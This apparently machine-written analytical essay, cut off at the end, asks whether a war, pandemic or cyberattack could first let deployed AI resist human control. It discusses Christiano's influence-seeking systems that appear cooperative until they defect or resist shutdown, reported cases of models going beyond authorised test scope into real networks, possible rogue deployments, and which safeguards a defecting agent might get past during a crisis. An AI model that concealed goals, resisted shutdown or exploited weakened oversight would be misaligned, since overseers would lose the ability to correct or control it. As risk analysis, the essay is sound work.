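# Whether a war, pandemic, financial collapse or cyberattack could suddenly let widely deployed AI resist human control

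## The claim that a crisis could be the first moment AI resistance succeeds

Some writers think that AI systems' first real chance to resist human control would come from a war, a pandemic, a financial collapse or a cyberattack. They have in mind a world where many AI systems, none of them overwhelmingly powerful, take over ordinary work in companies, ministries and armed forces, and for long stretches nothing goes badly wrong. People who worry about losing control of AI have mostly pictured a single very powerful system breaking out of a laboratory instead.

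In a hypothetical country, AI systems route most of the freight, write and maintain most of the software, and do much of the armed forces' planning and intelligence work. Human staff check samples of what the systems do, can switch any of them off, and could do the work by hand for a few days. After years without trouble, a neighbour attacks. The army calls up half the engineers who supervised the freight system. Damaged cables cut the ministry off from its regional offices, and officials who used to approve each change tell the systems to go ahead without them. The people who could stop the AI systems are now fewer and busier, and see less of what is happening, even though the systems are no more capable than before.

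The attack is an *exogenous crisis*, a severe shock that the AI systems in question did not cause. The term excludes the more familiar scenario in which AI systems create the emergency themselves, say by releasing a pathogen or crashing a market to weaken their overseers. A crisis that involves other AI systems can still be exogenous. If the neighbour used AI agents to attack the power grid, for example, the attack would be exogenous for the defending country's freight and software systems as long as they did not help cause it. The term describes only how a crisis starts, so systems that did not cause a shock can still make it worse.

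*Latent AI power* is what deployed AI systems could do against people's wishes if they stopped cooperating, whether or not they ever would. *Human response capacity* is people's ability, with their tools and the AI systems that stay loyal, to notice misbehaving AI, stop it and recover. The difference between them is the *safety margin*:

safety margin = human response capacity − latent AI power

Nobody has a unit for either quantity, so this is bookkeeping for an argument and not a measurement. Resistance could succeed when the margin falls below zero, and it can get there from either side. In the example both sides move: the country loses supervisors, and it also gives the systems more authority because people are too few, too slow or cut off, which is *emergency delegation*. AI power is *decisive* when resistance would succeed and people could not reverse it. A system that holds a port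 for a week and then loses it has not met that standard. (One system might hold decisive power alone, or many might hold it only together, a distinction that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked out.)

*Misalignment* is a difference between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended. *Defection* happens when a system deliberately stops cooperating with people and starts resisting their control. A *correlated failure* happens when many systems fail or defect at about the same time for the same reason, whether or not they communicate.

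### Why slow progress looks reassuring

Much of the argument over AI takeover has been about speed. In the older scenario, known as "foom", an AI system repeatedly improves its own design, and before long one project owns something stronger than everyone else combined. The builders would have to get the system's goals right before it took off, because nobody could correct them afterwards.

The *gradualist argument* is that controlling AI is much easier if progress is slow and spread out, rather than a sudden leap ("foom"), because people can find and fix failures before any is fatal. Gradualists deny that everything will ever depend on a single system. They expect AI systems to gain control a little with each generation. On this view, no release has to be perfect, because none could take over by itself, and developers can see what goes wrong in use and fix it in the next version. Gradualists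 often cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose erratic behaviour towards users was public and gave developers something to correct in later models. One defender of the argument compares the process to human genetic engineering. If each generation were slightly healthier and cleverer than the last, there would be no year in which "the superhuman" arrived. The enhanced people could in theory stage a coup, but they would more likely gain power through ordinary careers and elections.

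OpenAI has made a version of this its policy. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says the caution it showed in withholding GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use would suit a world where dangerous AI arrives in one jump. If AI instead develops continuously, OpenAI argues, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so it releases systems step by step.

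The argument came up recently in a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI will kill everyone. Clara Collier objected in a review titled *More Was Possible* that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal".

Yudkowsky's side replies that the danger remains however gradual AI progress is. While AI systems are still too weak to defeat humans, people survive a failure and can study it. Once AI systems could win if they tried, a failure removes the people who would have learned from it. Methods tested only in the first period must therefore work the first time they are needed in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to deciding whether to make a co-worker dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town,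 but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay replying to the review, makes the same point using the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers have learned a lot from earlier space flights that would help them deflect it, but they would still get only one attempt, because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. On this view, catching a weaker AI in a failed takeover is useful practice on a related and probably easier problem.

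One sceptic of the reply argued that a difference between the settings before and after does not show that they differ in a way that breaks anything, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, adds that failures would grow visibly in size well before they became fatal. In a follow-up to the essay, Collier explained that she sees a strong argument that people *might* be fine because progress is gradual, but no guarantee that they will be. She disagrees more deeply with the idea that some level of intelligence is enough for takeover. She calls taking over the world "a two-place function" because it depends on both what the AI can do and how people respond. She expects a very wide range of ability in which AI systems outdo human experts but still could not win single-handedly. She thinks the outcome in that range depends largely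 on the choices of people and of the AI systems working with them.

This is a good objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, but if the outcome depends on how people respond, then a crisis that wrecks their response can let AI resistance succeed where it would previously have failed. This could happen without a new model or a jump in ability, so a review of the latest release would find nothing new to examine. Gradualists' reasons for thinking that latent AI power grows slowly do not apply to human response capacity, which a war can cut within days.

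A gradualist could fairly reply that societies go through small emergencies all the time, and that people can also learn from watching AI systems during floods and regional blackouts. This helps if small crises resemble large ones in the ways that matter, but less so if the systems could tell during a regional blackout that the rest of the country could still respond.

### Christiano's "heightened vulnerability"

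Yudkowsky and Soares allow for thousands of superhuman systems around the world, all waiting for a day when they calculate that a change of strategy would succeed militarily. In an older version of the idea, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an outside crisis determines the timing. Christiano wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He assumed that AI would be deployed reasonably broadly, and warned that if progress were fast enough, the future would look more like the stock image.

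The first half of his essay, "going out with a whimper", describes a slow loss of control. AI systems get very good at improving whatever is easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and those measures match what people wanted less and less. The second half, "going out with a bang", reaches the crisis claim in several steps.

Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies (ways of deciding what to do) and keeps those that score well in training. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation would also score well, because doing the task well is a good way to gain influence. Developers could not distinguish it from a policy that aims only to do the job by looking at the score alone.

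Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such policies. He was worried because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was partly reassured because training modifies successful policies gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But later, he thought, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise the score just as well as a slightly better grasp of the goal. He thought it "very plausible" that people would encounter influence-seeking by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would get it almost every time even if they worked hard to prevent it.

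Once such systems exist, they are hard to remove. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. Weeding these systems out requires understanding them better than they understand the methods used to detect them. Once AI systems become more sophisticated than people, automated systems have to do the weeding, and they are subject to the same pressure.

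For a long time, influence-seeking systems would earn money for their owners, give sensible advice and appear as innocuous as possible. Occasionally one would fail badly. Christiano imagined an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defends itself when people try to shut it down. People would broadly understand the danger but struggle to say how large it was, and precautions would be expensive. They might not act without a clear warning, and Christiano observed that a society that is good at stopping small failures early may never see a medium-sized one.

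Eventually, he wrote, society reaches a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure. Until then, an influence-seeking system does best by cooperating, since people would otherwise catch and replace it. Past that point, it has more to gain from the influence it could hold after a catastrophe than from maintaining good relations with existing institutions.

Christiano expected the loss of control to come during "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that would be the first moment at which recovery is impossible and would create local shocks that could trigger a catastrophe. In his scenario, a few automated systems go wrong in response to a shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, pushing other systems further from the conditions they were trained in until they fail too.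 Frightened people make it worse as the incentives that normally keep them at their posts break down. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and costly prior effort to depend less on brittle machines. Unlike after an ordinary accident or war, people would still face a population of capable influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

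Most of the claim rests on the first of his two reasons. If the safety margin shrinks slowly and crises reduce it further from time to time, it will probably first drop below zero in a crisis, just as a slowly rising sea first comes over a sea wall in a storm, years before the calm level reaches the top. This reasoning fails if AI power grows enormously within a few months, because the margin could then vanish without a crisis. So people who expect slow progress have to take the objection seriously, while those who expect foom, a sudden explosion in AI power, can mostly ignore it.

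Christiano's account also fails to distinguish two mechanisms. In one, systems defect because they recognize that defecting would now benefit them. In the other, systems malfunction because the world has stopped resembling their training, and no system needs to notice an opportunity. Both produce correlated failure, and either could set off the other, but they call for different evidence. Tests of whether a model schemes, for example, provide little evidence about whether freight software can cope with a closed strait, and vice versa. The systems respond to the state of the margin only in the defection mechanism.

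Christiano did not think a crisis was necessary. In another version of the ending, law enforcement, bureaucracies and militaries have become so automated that leaders hold authority in name only. Military leaders issue an order, find it ignored, and run into the same problem when they try to respond. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Christiano listed war among the "exacerbating factors", along with fast progress and people not paying attention. He wanted readers to see that the basic risk existed even if things continued almost as usual. Another participant complained that his phrasing led readers to imagine a catastrophe without force, and pointed out that any army worth having would be robotic by the time AI systems were in conflict with humanity.

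The essay is not based on data or a model, and Christiano cautioned that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. It is useful because it lays out a mechanism, and readers can check whether each step holds for the systems a society actually runs.

### Collapse without any defection

A crisis could also bring down a society full of AI systems even if none of them turned against people. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the fullest account of this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. ("Decisive" here means abrupt, which differs from the sense defined above.) Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-related disruptions build up and interact, gradually making economies and political institutions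 less resilient, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

She borrows her method from systems analysis, which engineers and ecologists use to follow a disturbance through a network. A disturbance might start as a software bug or a bad trade. It spreads along the connections between systems and grows where one system builds on another's errors or where effects loop back to their source. Past some threshold, the whole network shifts into a different state, as a glass under increasing pressure suddenly shatters. The AI systems in this account each disturb their own cluster of institutions, rather than reaching everything at once as a superintelligence could, and the damage comes from the clusters interacting.

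Her worked example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of global wealth. Fake media have made public argument close to impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and rival blocs run separate digital economies. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. The emergency response suffers because years of disinformation have left people unwilling to believe official instructions. Small errors in AI systems that hardly mattered in calm conditions now spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too absorbed in their own troubles to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

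Kasirzadeh invented these numbers for a thought experiment, so they are not evidence that anything like this will happen. She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that none of them was as tightly connected as the modern world, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic also gives the objection some support, because most institutions survived it even though it disrupted nearly everything. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, which she takes as a reason to build better monitoring. She leaves the simulations that would test her hypothesis to future work.

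Christiano's account depends on AI systems having become powerful, with some of them waiting for a chance to defect, whereas Kasirzadeh's depends on society having lost its ability to absorb shocks. In her account, the AI systems may have no hostile aims, and several of the worst harms come from people misusing them. It is therefore not a story about AI resistance, and even perfect alignment would not prevent most of the harm she describes. It still bears on the claim because distrust, lost manual skills and fragile markets all lower human response capacity before the crisis starts. The same blackout would then leave less of that capacity intact, and if some of the AI systems were disposed to defect, they would face weaker opposition.

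Her trigger also shows that a crisis is exogenous only relative to particular systems. The attack on the grids is exogenous to the freight and trading systems of 2040 if criminals or a foreign state launched it with other tools, however much AI it involved, but not if those systems launched it themselves.

### Four premises

For a crisis to be the first moment at which resistance succeeds, four things have to be true.

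1. Latent AI power is large. It has to be large enough that a shock could use up the remaining margin, though not so large that the margin was already gone in peacetime. If AI systems cannot do much without human hands, the worst crisis will not give them control.
2. A crisis cuts human response capacity more than it cuts AI power. This is far from obvious, because AI systems need electricity, networks and repairs, and wars destroy those too.
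3. Many systems act or fail together. People can usually isolate and replace one rogue system, even in a bad week. They would have much more trouble if the freight, software and defence systems all went at once.
4. Earlier observation does not cover the case. If years of good behaviour, or testing designed for the purpose, did tell people how the systems would act when resistance could work, they could find the problem in time, and the gradualist argument would stand.

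The four premises are not independent, so multiplying separate guesses for them could give a figure that is far off. Even odds on each, for example, would put the whole claim at about 6 percent. Emergency delegation raises AI power just as human capacity falls, so it supports the first two premises together. The third and fourth are linked where many systems run on copies of the same model, because testers who miss a flaw in one copy have missed it in all of them.

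The claim concerns when resistance could succeed, not whether AI systems want to resist, so all four premises could be true in a country whose AI systems never resist anything. Jakub Kraus, discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. The crisis claim addresses the second question and has some bearing on the third, but it doesn't address the first. If developers have solved alignment, a country might spend an entire war with its safety margin below zero and suffer no harm as a result, and quite possibly nobody would ever find out that the margin had been negative.

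## Listing what deployed AI could do without human consent, and what it needs from people

Whether latent AI power is large enough for a crisis to matter depends mostly on ordinary facts, such as which passwords a company has given its software agent and who can still restart a server by hand. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.) In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI systems, offer a way to collect these facts. They reviewed 130 works and found no agreement on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or how strong they would have to be, so they focus instead on what the people deploying a system decide.

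### Context, access and authority

The inventory starts with each system's *deployment context*, meaning what the system is for and where it works. An army might use one AI system to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets. Both work in the same environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm, and if complexity and lack of time would help it spread before anyone could step in. They name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would forbid some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

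*Affordances* are the resources and openings a system can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to run code. *Permissions* are the actions people have authorised it to take with them. A system might have access to a social media site without authority to publish there, or the reverse. Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires.

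An inventory of latent AI power should include everything a system can reach, except what something outside the system actually blocks. Some limits are enforced by separate software that blocks a change until a human approves it, and the AI system can't make the change unless it finds a way around that software. Other limits are only sentences in the system's instructions, which a defecting system would ignore.

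The written list can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January 2026, which the company found at least six months later. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

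In another test that went wrong, the internet connection had been switched on deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. An inventory taken beforehand would have been wrong about what the model could access in Anthropic's four cases, and in AISI's it would have relied too much on the model staying within its permissions.

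### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues define a *state of vulnerability* as one in which an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough resources, access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once triggered. In their view the trigger is always a malfunction, and they count misalignment as a kind of malfunction. People could create this state by giving AI systems access in order to save money or keep up with rivals. An AI system could also create it by getting around its limits and acquiring the access itself.

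This is a weaker condition than decisive AI power. Their "loss of control" includes "bounded" disasters, which people can contain, though with heavy losses, as well as "strict" ones such as human extinction. If an AI system blacked out half a country for two weeks, that could be a bounded loss of control even if engineers then removed it. A society can therefore be in a state of vulnerability while its safety margin is still above zero.

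Stix and colleagues think that society will probably reach this state, and that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control. The first claim is plausible, since the commercial and military pressures they describe are real. The second is weaker. It rests on a diagram of branching possibilities, and they deliberately don't estimate how likely any scenario is. The safe branch also requires that an AI system never seriously malfunctions while in service.

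More usefully, they argue that people must reassess the risk whenever a system's context, access or permissions change, and a crisis can change all three in a week. How much access AI would need to resist human control also depends on who is available to stop it, so losing supervisors can make a society vulnerable too.

### A worked example: the power company

Suppose a regional electricity company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The job sounds dull, but the environment is critical infrastructure. An inventory for this invented company might look like this:

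| What the agent can reach | What it may do there | What it could do if it defected |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and the public outage map | Change them without approval | Send false bills and give hospitals wrong repair times |
| Software behind the control-room screens | Propose changes for an engineer to approve | Hide faults from the dispatchers, if a harmful change gets through |
| The network leading to substation switches | Read data only | Cut off whole districts, if it can break through the barrier |
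| Backups | Make new copies | Spoil the copies, so that recovery takes weeks |
| Email to contractors | Order routine repairs | Send crews to the wrong places |

Most of the serious entries depend on whether a barrier holds. The engineer's approval is a weak check if the agent also maintains the approval software, or if the engineer has sixty changes to approve in a morning. The barrier in front of the substations may also be weaker than it looks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview beat Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 tries. No model had beaten it before. A real company's network could be harder or easier to get through, but read-only access is a less reassuring safeguard than it was a year ago.

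The next step is to trace how the damage would spread. A long blackout would stop water pumps and phone masts, and without phones it is harder to direct repair crews. The company would also want to know whether the AI systems at the water utility and the phone operator depend on the same electricity supply, or on software that the agent maintains.

Crews can work switches by hand, and engineers can disconnect the agent and rebuild from a backup it could never reach. As long as people can do these things, the agent could cause a week of severe disruption, but it couldn't keep control of the grid. The company could still gradually become vulnerable through decisions that look sensible at the time, such as connecting the agent directly to the switches to avoid staffing a night shift, or not replacing the last dispatcher who knew the manual procedure.

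### Abilities and access in late 2026

The best-documented change of 2026 is in AI systems' ability to break into computer networks. AISI measures this ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In AISI's April tests, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

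By December the models had beaten a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

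AISI ran these tests under conditions that favored the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions seriously limit what the results show about whether a criminal could use the public version to break into a real company.

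They matter less for an AI system that already works inside an organisation during a crisis, because its account on the network would give it a head start anyway and the security team may be dealing with something else. The effect of the missing safeguards is harder to judge. Developers build safeguards mainly to stop users from getting help with attacks, and they might or might not stop a model that attacks on its own initiative.

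The result may also overstate the danger. The testers had set the models the task of attacking, so the result is evidence of their ability to attack, not their inclination to. Even a distracted security team is better than none, and AISI has noted that its ranges lack the defensive tools of a well-guarded network and don't penalise models for setting off alerts. A defecting system would probably need to stay hidden for much longer than 15 hours, and Zero Energy provides little evidence about whether it could.

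Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent and 39 percent. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, and AISI thinks its own results support that rating. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

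Evidence about access is patchier, and the best of it comes from AI companies, whose agents write and run code on company computers. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

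In February and March 2026, METR also examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very robust. Monitoring caught more than 80 percent of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. The assessment did not cover indirect ways of undermining human control, which include some of the slower routes to power.

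Governments are also bringing AI into their own networks. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a project to explore how the most advanced models can help defend public bodies against hackers. To defend a network well, an AI system needs to see much of it. That access adds to human response capacity while the system remains under human control, and to latent AI power if it resists that control. The US armed forces use AI in their Maven targeting system, and banks and trading firms use it too. An inventory of deployed AI has to record what each system can do without human approval, as well as who uses it.

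The last entry covers *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and run. No developer can switch off a copy running on someone else's computers. AISI found in 2025 that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. It later found smaller gaps but cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match the big jumps closed ones made in spring 2026.

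### What AI systems need from people

AI runs in data centres that need constant power and cooling. If the grid fails, batteries carry a typical data centre for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute's widely used standards require at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for a day or two. After that, people have to deliver more by tanker. Some newer sites generate their own electricity from gas, but they depend on pipelines that people run. Densely packed AI processors also overheat within minutes if cooling stops.

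Hardware wears out more slowly. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, or roughly one every three hours. More than half came from problems with the processors. Even if every such problem had destroyed a processor (most probably didn't), only about a tenth of the processors would have been lost in a year at that rate. A huge training run can stop when one part fails, but a finished model can run on a small group of processors and move to others when some break. An unattended site with power and cooling could therefore keep running copies of existing models for months, but training new ones would become much harder.

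Replacing processors takes an industry that no AI system controls. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips by the usual estimates, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. War around Taiwan could cut the supply of new chips almost at once, but processors already installed would keep working. The need for new chips therefore strongly limits AI systems that try to grow or survive for decades, but does little to limit what they could do during a six-month emergency.

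AI systems also need network links. A model in an isolated data centre can keep computing, but it can no longer run a distant port. Electricity and rent cost money, which ultimately comes from customers. In an emergency, a government might pay the bills itself, particularly if the AI systems are running its hospitals or air defences.

### Would the AI fail before the people did?

These needs support a good objection. A crisis bad enough to overwhelm people would also cut power, break cables and stop repairs, so the AI would fail before society did. People lived for millennia without data centres, which may not last a week unattended. If this is right, crises tend to reduce latent AI power at least as fast as human response capacity, and the safety margin might even grow.

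The objection is convincing against the idea that today's AI systems could win by outliving humanity, because they would need mines, power stations, chip factories and robots to run them all. It also holds for crises that destroy infrastructure everywhere, but many crises don't. A pandemic can send the engineers home while the servers keep running. In a war, a government may save its last fuel for the data centres it uses to plan its defence, so some AI systems could have more reliable electricity than most citizens.

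AI systems that resisted human control would need only some sites to keep running, because one model can serve many users and its files can be copied. But this would give them only limited protection, because people can find a large data centre from its power consumption and cut its cables. A few hidden machines running open-weight models would be harder to find but could do much less.

The stronger reply is that AI systems don't need to be self-sufficient if people can't manage without them. Suppose a government suspects the AI systems that route a region's food deliveries. It can switch them off at once. If the shops have four days' food and planners can get a paper system working in three, the shops won't run out. If the food lasts two days and the paper system takes a week, officials will have a strong reason to switch the suspect systems back on. This dependence builds up without anyone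 having to plan it, as companies stop paying for manual alternatives they never use.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course, which could happen while people stay alive and even prosperous. But they insist that delegating a lot of work to AI doesn't establish such a loss, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems they could use, and institutions able to change the arrangement. In the food example, a second company's model might replace the first within hours if the contracts and connections were ready and it didn't have the same fault.

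AI's physical dependence on people limits its power, but a government can use that limit only if it can withstand the consequences of cutting off the AI's supplies. An inventory should therefore record, for each important service, how long the AI system would last without human help and how long the people who rely on the service would last without the AI system. The second is usually harder to find out, because somebody has to switch the system off and see.

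### METR's explanation for the low risk

Anthropic published a risk report on its own models on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. It also argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by known misalignment, or by hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. If the hidden misalignment were pervasive, Anthropic considers prevention only "somewhat likely".

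METR published an outside review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the low rating as their best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

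The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. Their judgement also covers only one company's models in July and doesn't assume a war or a pandemic. Still, the main protection was limited capability, which is worrying because that protection is the most likely to weaken. OpenAI's hacking results from November show how quickly an ability can change, although they come from different models and hacking is only one of the abilities that matter.

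### What is already large

Evidence from late 2026 indicates that AI systems are already very skilled at breaking into networks, although evading an alert defence for months would take more skill. They probably also have extensive access to code and computers inside AI companies. Their access to hospitals, power grids and ministries is much less certain, because the public evidence comes mostly from trials and simulations. A country might have thousands of agents with dangerous permissions or almost none, so an estimate of its latent AI power could be far too high or far too low.

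Lasting rogue deployments and routine unsupervised AI control of essential services are still forecasts. AI systems that could build and supply their own data centres are the most distant prospect, but a crisis takeover wouldn't require them. For most countries, it has therefore not been established that AI has enough latent power for a shock to eliminate the remaining margin of human control. That could change sooner than progress in the models alone would suggest, because an operator can give an existing system wider permissions in an afternoon.

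## Calculating how a temporary shock changes the balance

Nobody knows how large the safety margin is, but simple arithmetic can show how its size, its rate of decline and the severity of crises combine. In the model below, the margin shrinks slowly until a crisis is severe enough to exceed what remains. All the numbers are invented, so the model is an illustration and not a forecast.

### A shrinking margin and random shocks

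The safety margin starts at M arbitrary units and falls by d units a month as AI systems gain abilities and access. Shocks arrive at random, on average r times a month. Each one briefly lowers the margin, which then returns to where it would have been without the shock. A shock doesn't affect how likely or severe later ones are.

Shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean s, so small shocks are common and larger ones are increasingly rare. The chance that a shock exceeds x points is e^(−x/s), where e is about 2.718.

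Engineers use a similar model for machine parts. *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold* (Cirillo and Hüsler, 2010) describes the simplest version, in which a part fails the first time a single shock exceeds a fixed threshold, however many smaller shocks it has survived. In the calculation here, the threshold is the margin, which shrinks instead of staying fixed.

Without any shocks, the margin reaches zero after M/d months. The chance that a shock gets it there sooner takes four steps to work out:

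1. After t months the margin is M − d·t, so a shock arriving then reaches zero with probability exp(−(M − d·t)/s).
2. Shocks of all sizes arrive at rate r, so shocks that are large enough arrive at rate r·exp(−(M − d·t)/s). This is a standard step in reliability theory. *A random shock model with mixed effect* (2014) covers the classical case, in which shocks arrive at random and each is fatal with a probability that changes over time.
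3. Adding up that rate over the whole M/d months gives the expected number of large enough shocks, H = (r·s/d)(1 − exp(−M/s)).
4. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−H). Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the same conversion for the monthly danger of losing control of AI: a danger of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11 percent.

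Put together:

chance that a shock causes the first crossing = 1 − exp[−(r·s/d)(1 − exp(−M/s))]

Suppose the margin starts at 30 points, the average shock takes 10 and r is 0.05, so a shock comes about every 20 months. Roughly one shock in twenty would wipe out the full starting margin. The chance that a shock causes the first crossing is about 38 percent if the margin falls by 1 point a month, and about 85 percent if it falls by 0.25 points a month.

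### Why a slower decline gives a higher figure

The slow decline takes 120 months instead of 30, so a society can expect six shocks during it instead of one or two. The society also spends four times as long at the low levels where a fairly ordinary shock is enough to cause a crossing. In both cases, about two-thirds of the expected crossings happen in the last third of the decline, when fewer than 10 points remain.

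A crisis also brings the crossing forward by more when the decline is slow. In cases where a shock causes the crossing before the calm trend would, the median crossing comes about eight months early if the decline is fast and nearly four years early if it is slow. People who had extrapolated the calm trend would expect the crossing too late by that amount.

The 85 percent figure describes how the margin would first run out, not how soon, so it doesn't show that slow progress is more dangerous. By month 30, the margin is certain to have reached zero in the fast case, with or without a crisis, while in the slow case there is only about a one in ten chance that a shock has taken it to zero.

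A slower transition also leaves more time to rebuild. Suppose people add 0.2 points a month by training supervisors and keeping manual alternatives working. If the margin would otherwise fall by 1 point a month, this postpones the calm crossing only from month 30 to about month 37. If it would otherwise fall by 0.25 points a month, the margin is still 24 points after ten years, and the chance of a crisis crossing during those years is about 34 percent. Without rebuilding, the margin would have run out by then even if no crisis occurred.

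Gan finds a related trade-off in a model of AI companies that doesn't include outside crises. Each month that a capable AI system is in use carries a risk, and developing a stronger system adds a risk that depends on how much more capable it is. Slowing down adds months of risk from use and leaves the risk from development unchanged, but it gives researchers more time to work on safety. In Gan's scenario, a lab that does only safety research for a period before resuming development faces an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

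Those figures rest on another group's guesses, and the 8 percent assumes that safety research reaches a minimum productivity, which nobody has measured. A slow transition improves a society's margin only if people use the extra years to rebuild, and nobody knows how many points a year of preparation would add, either.

### Holding the margin steady

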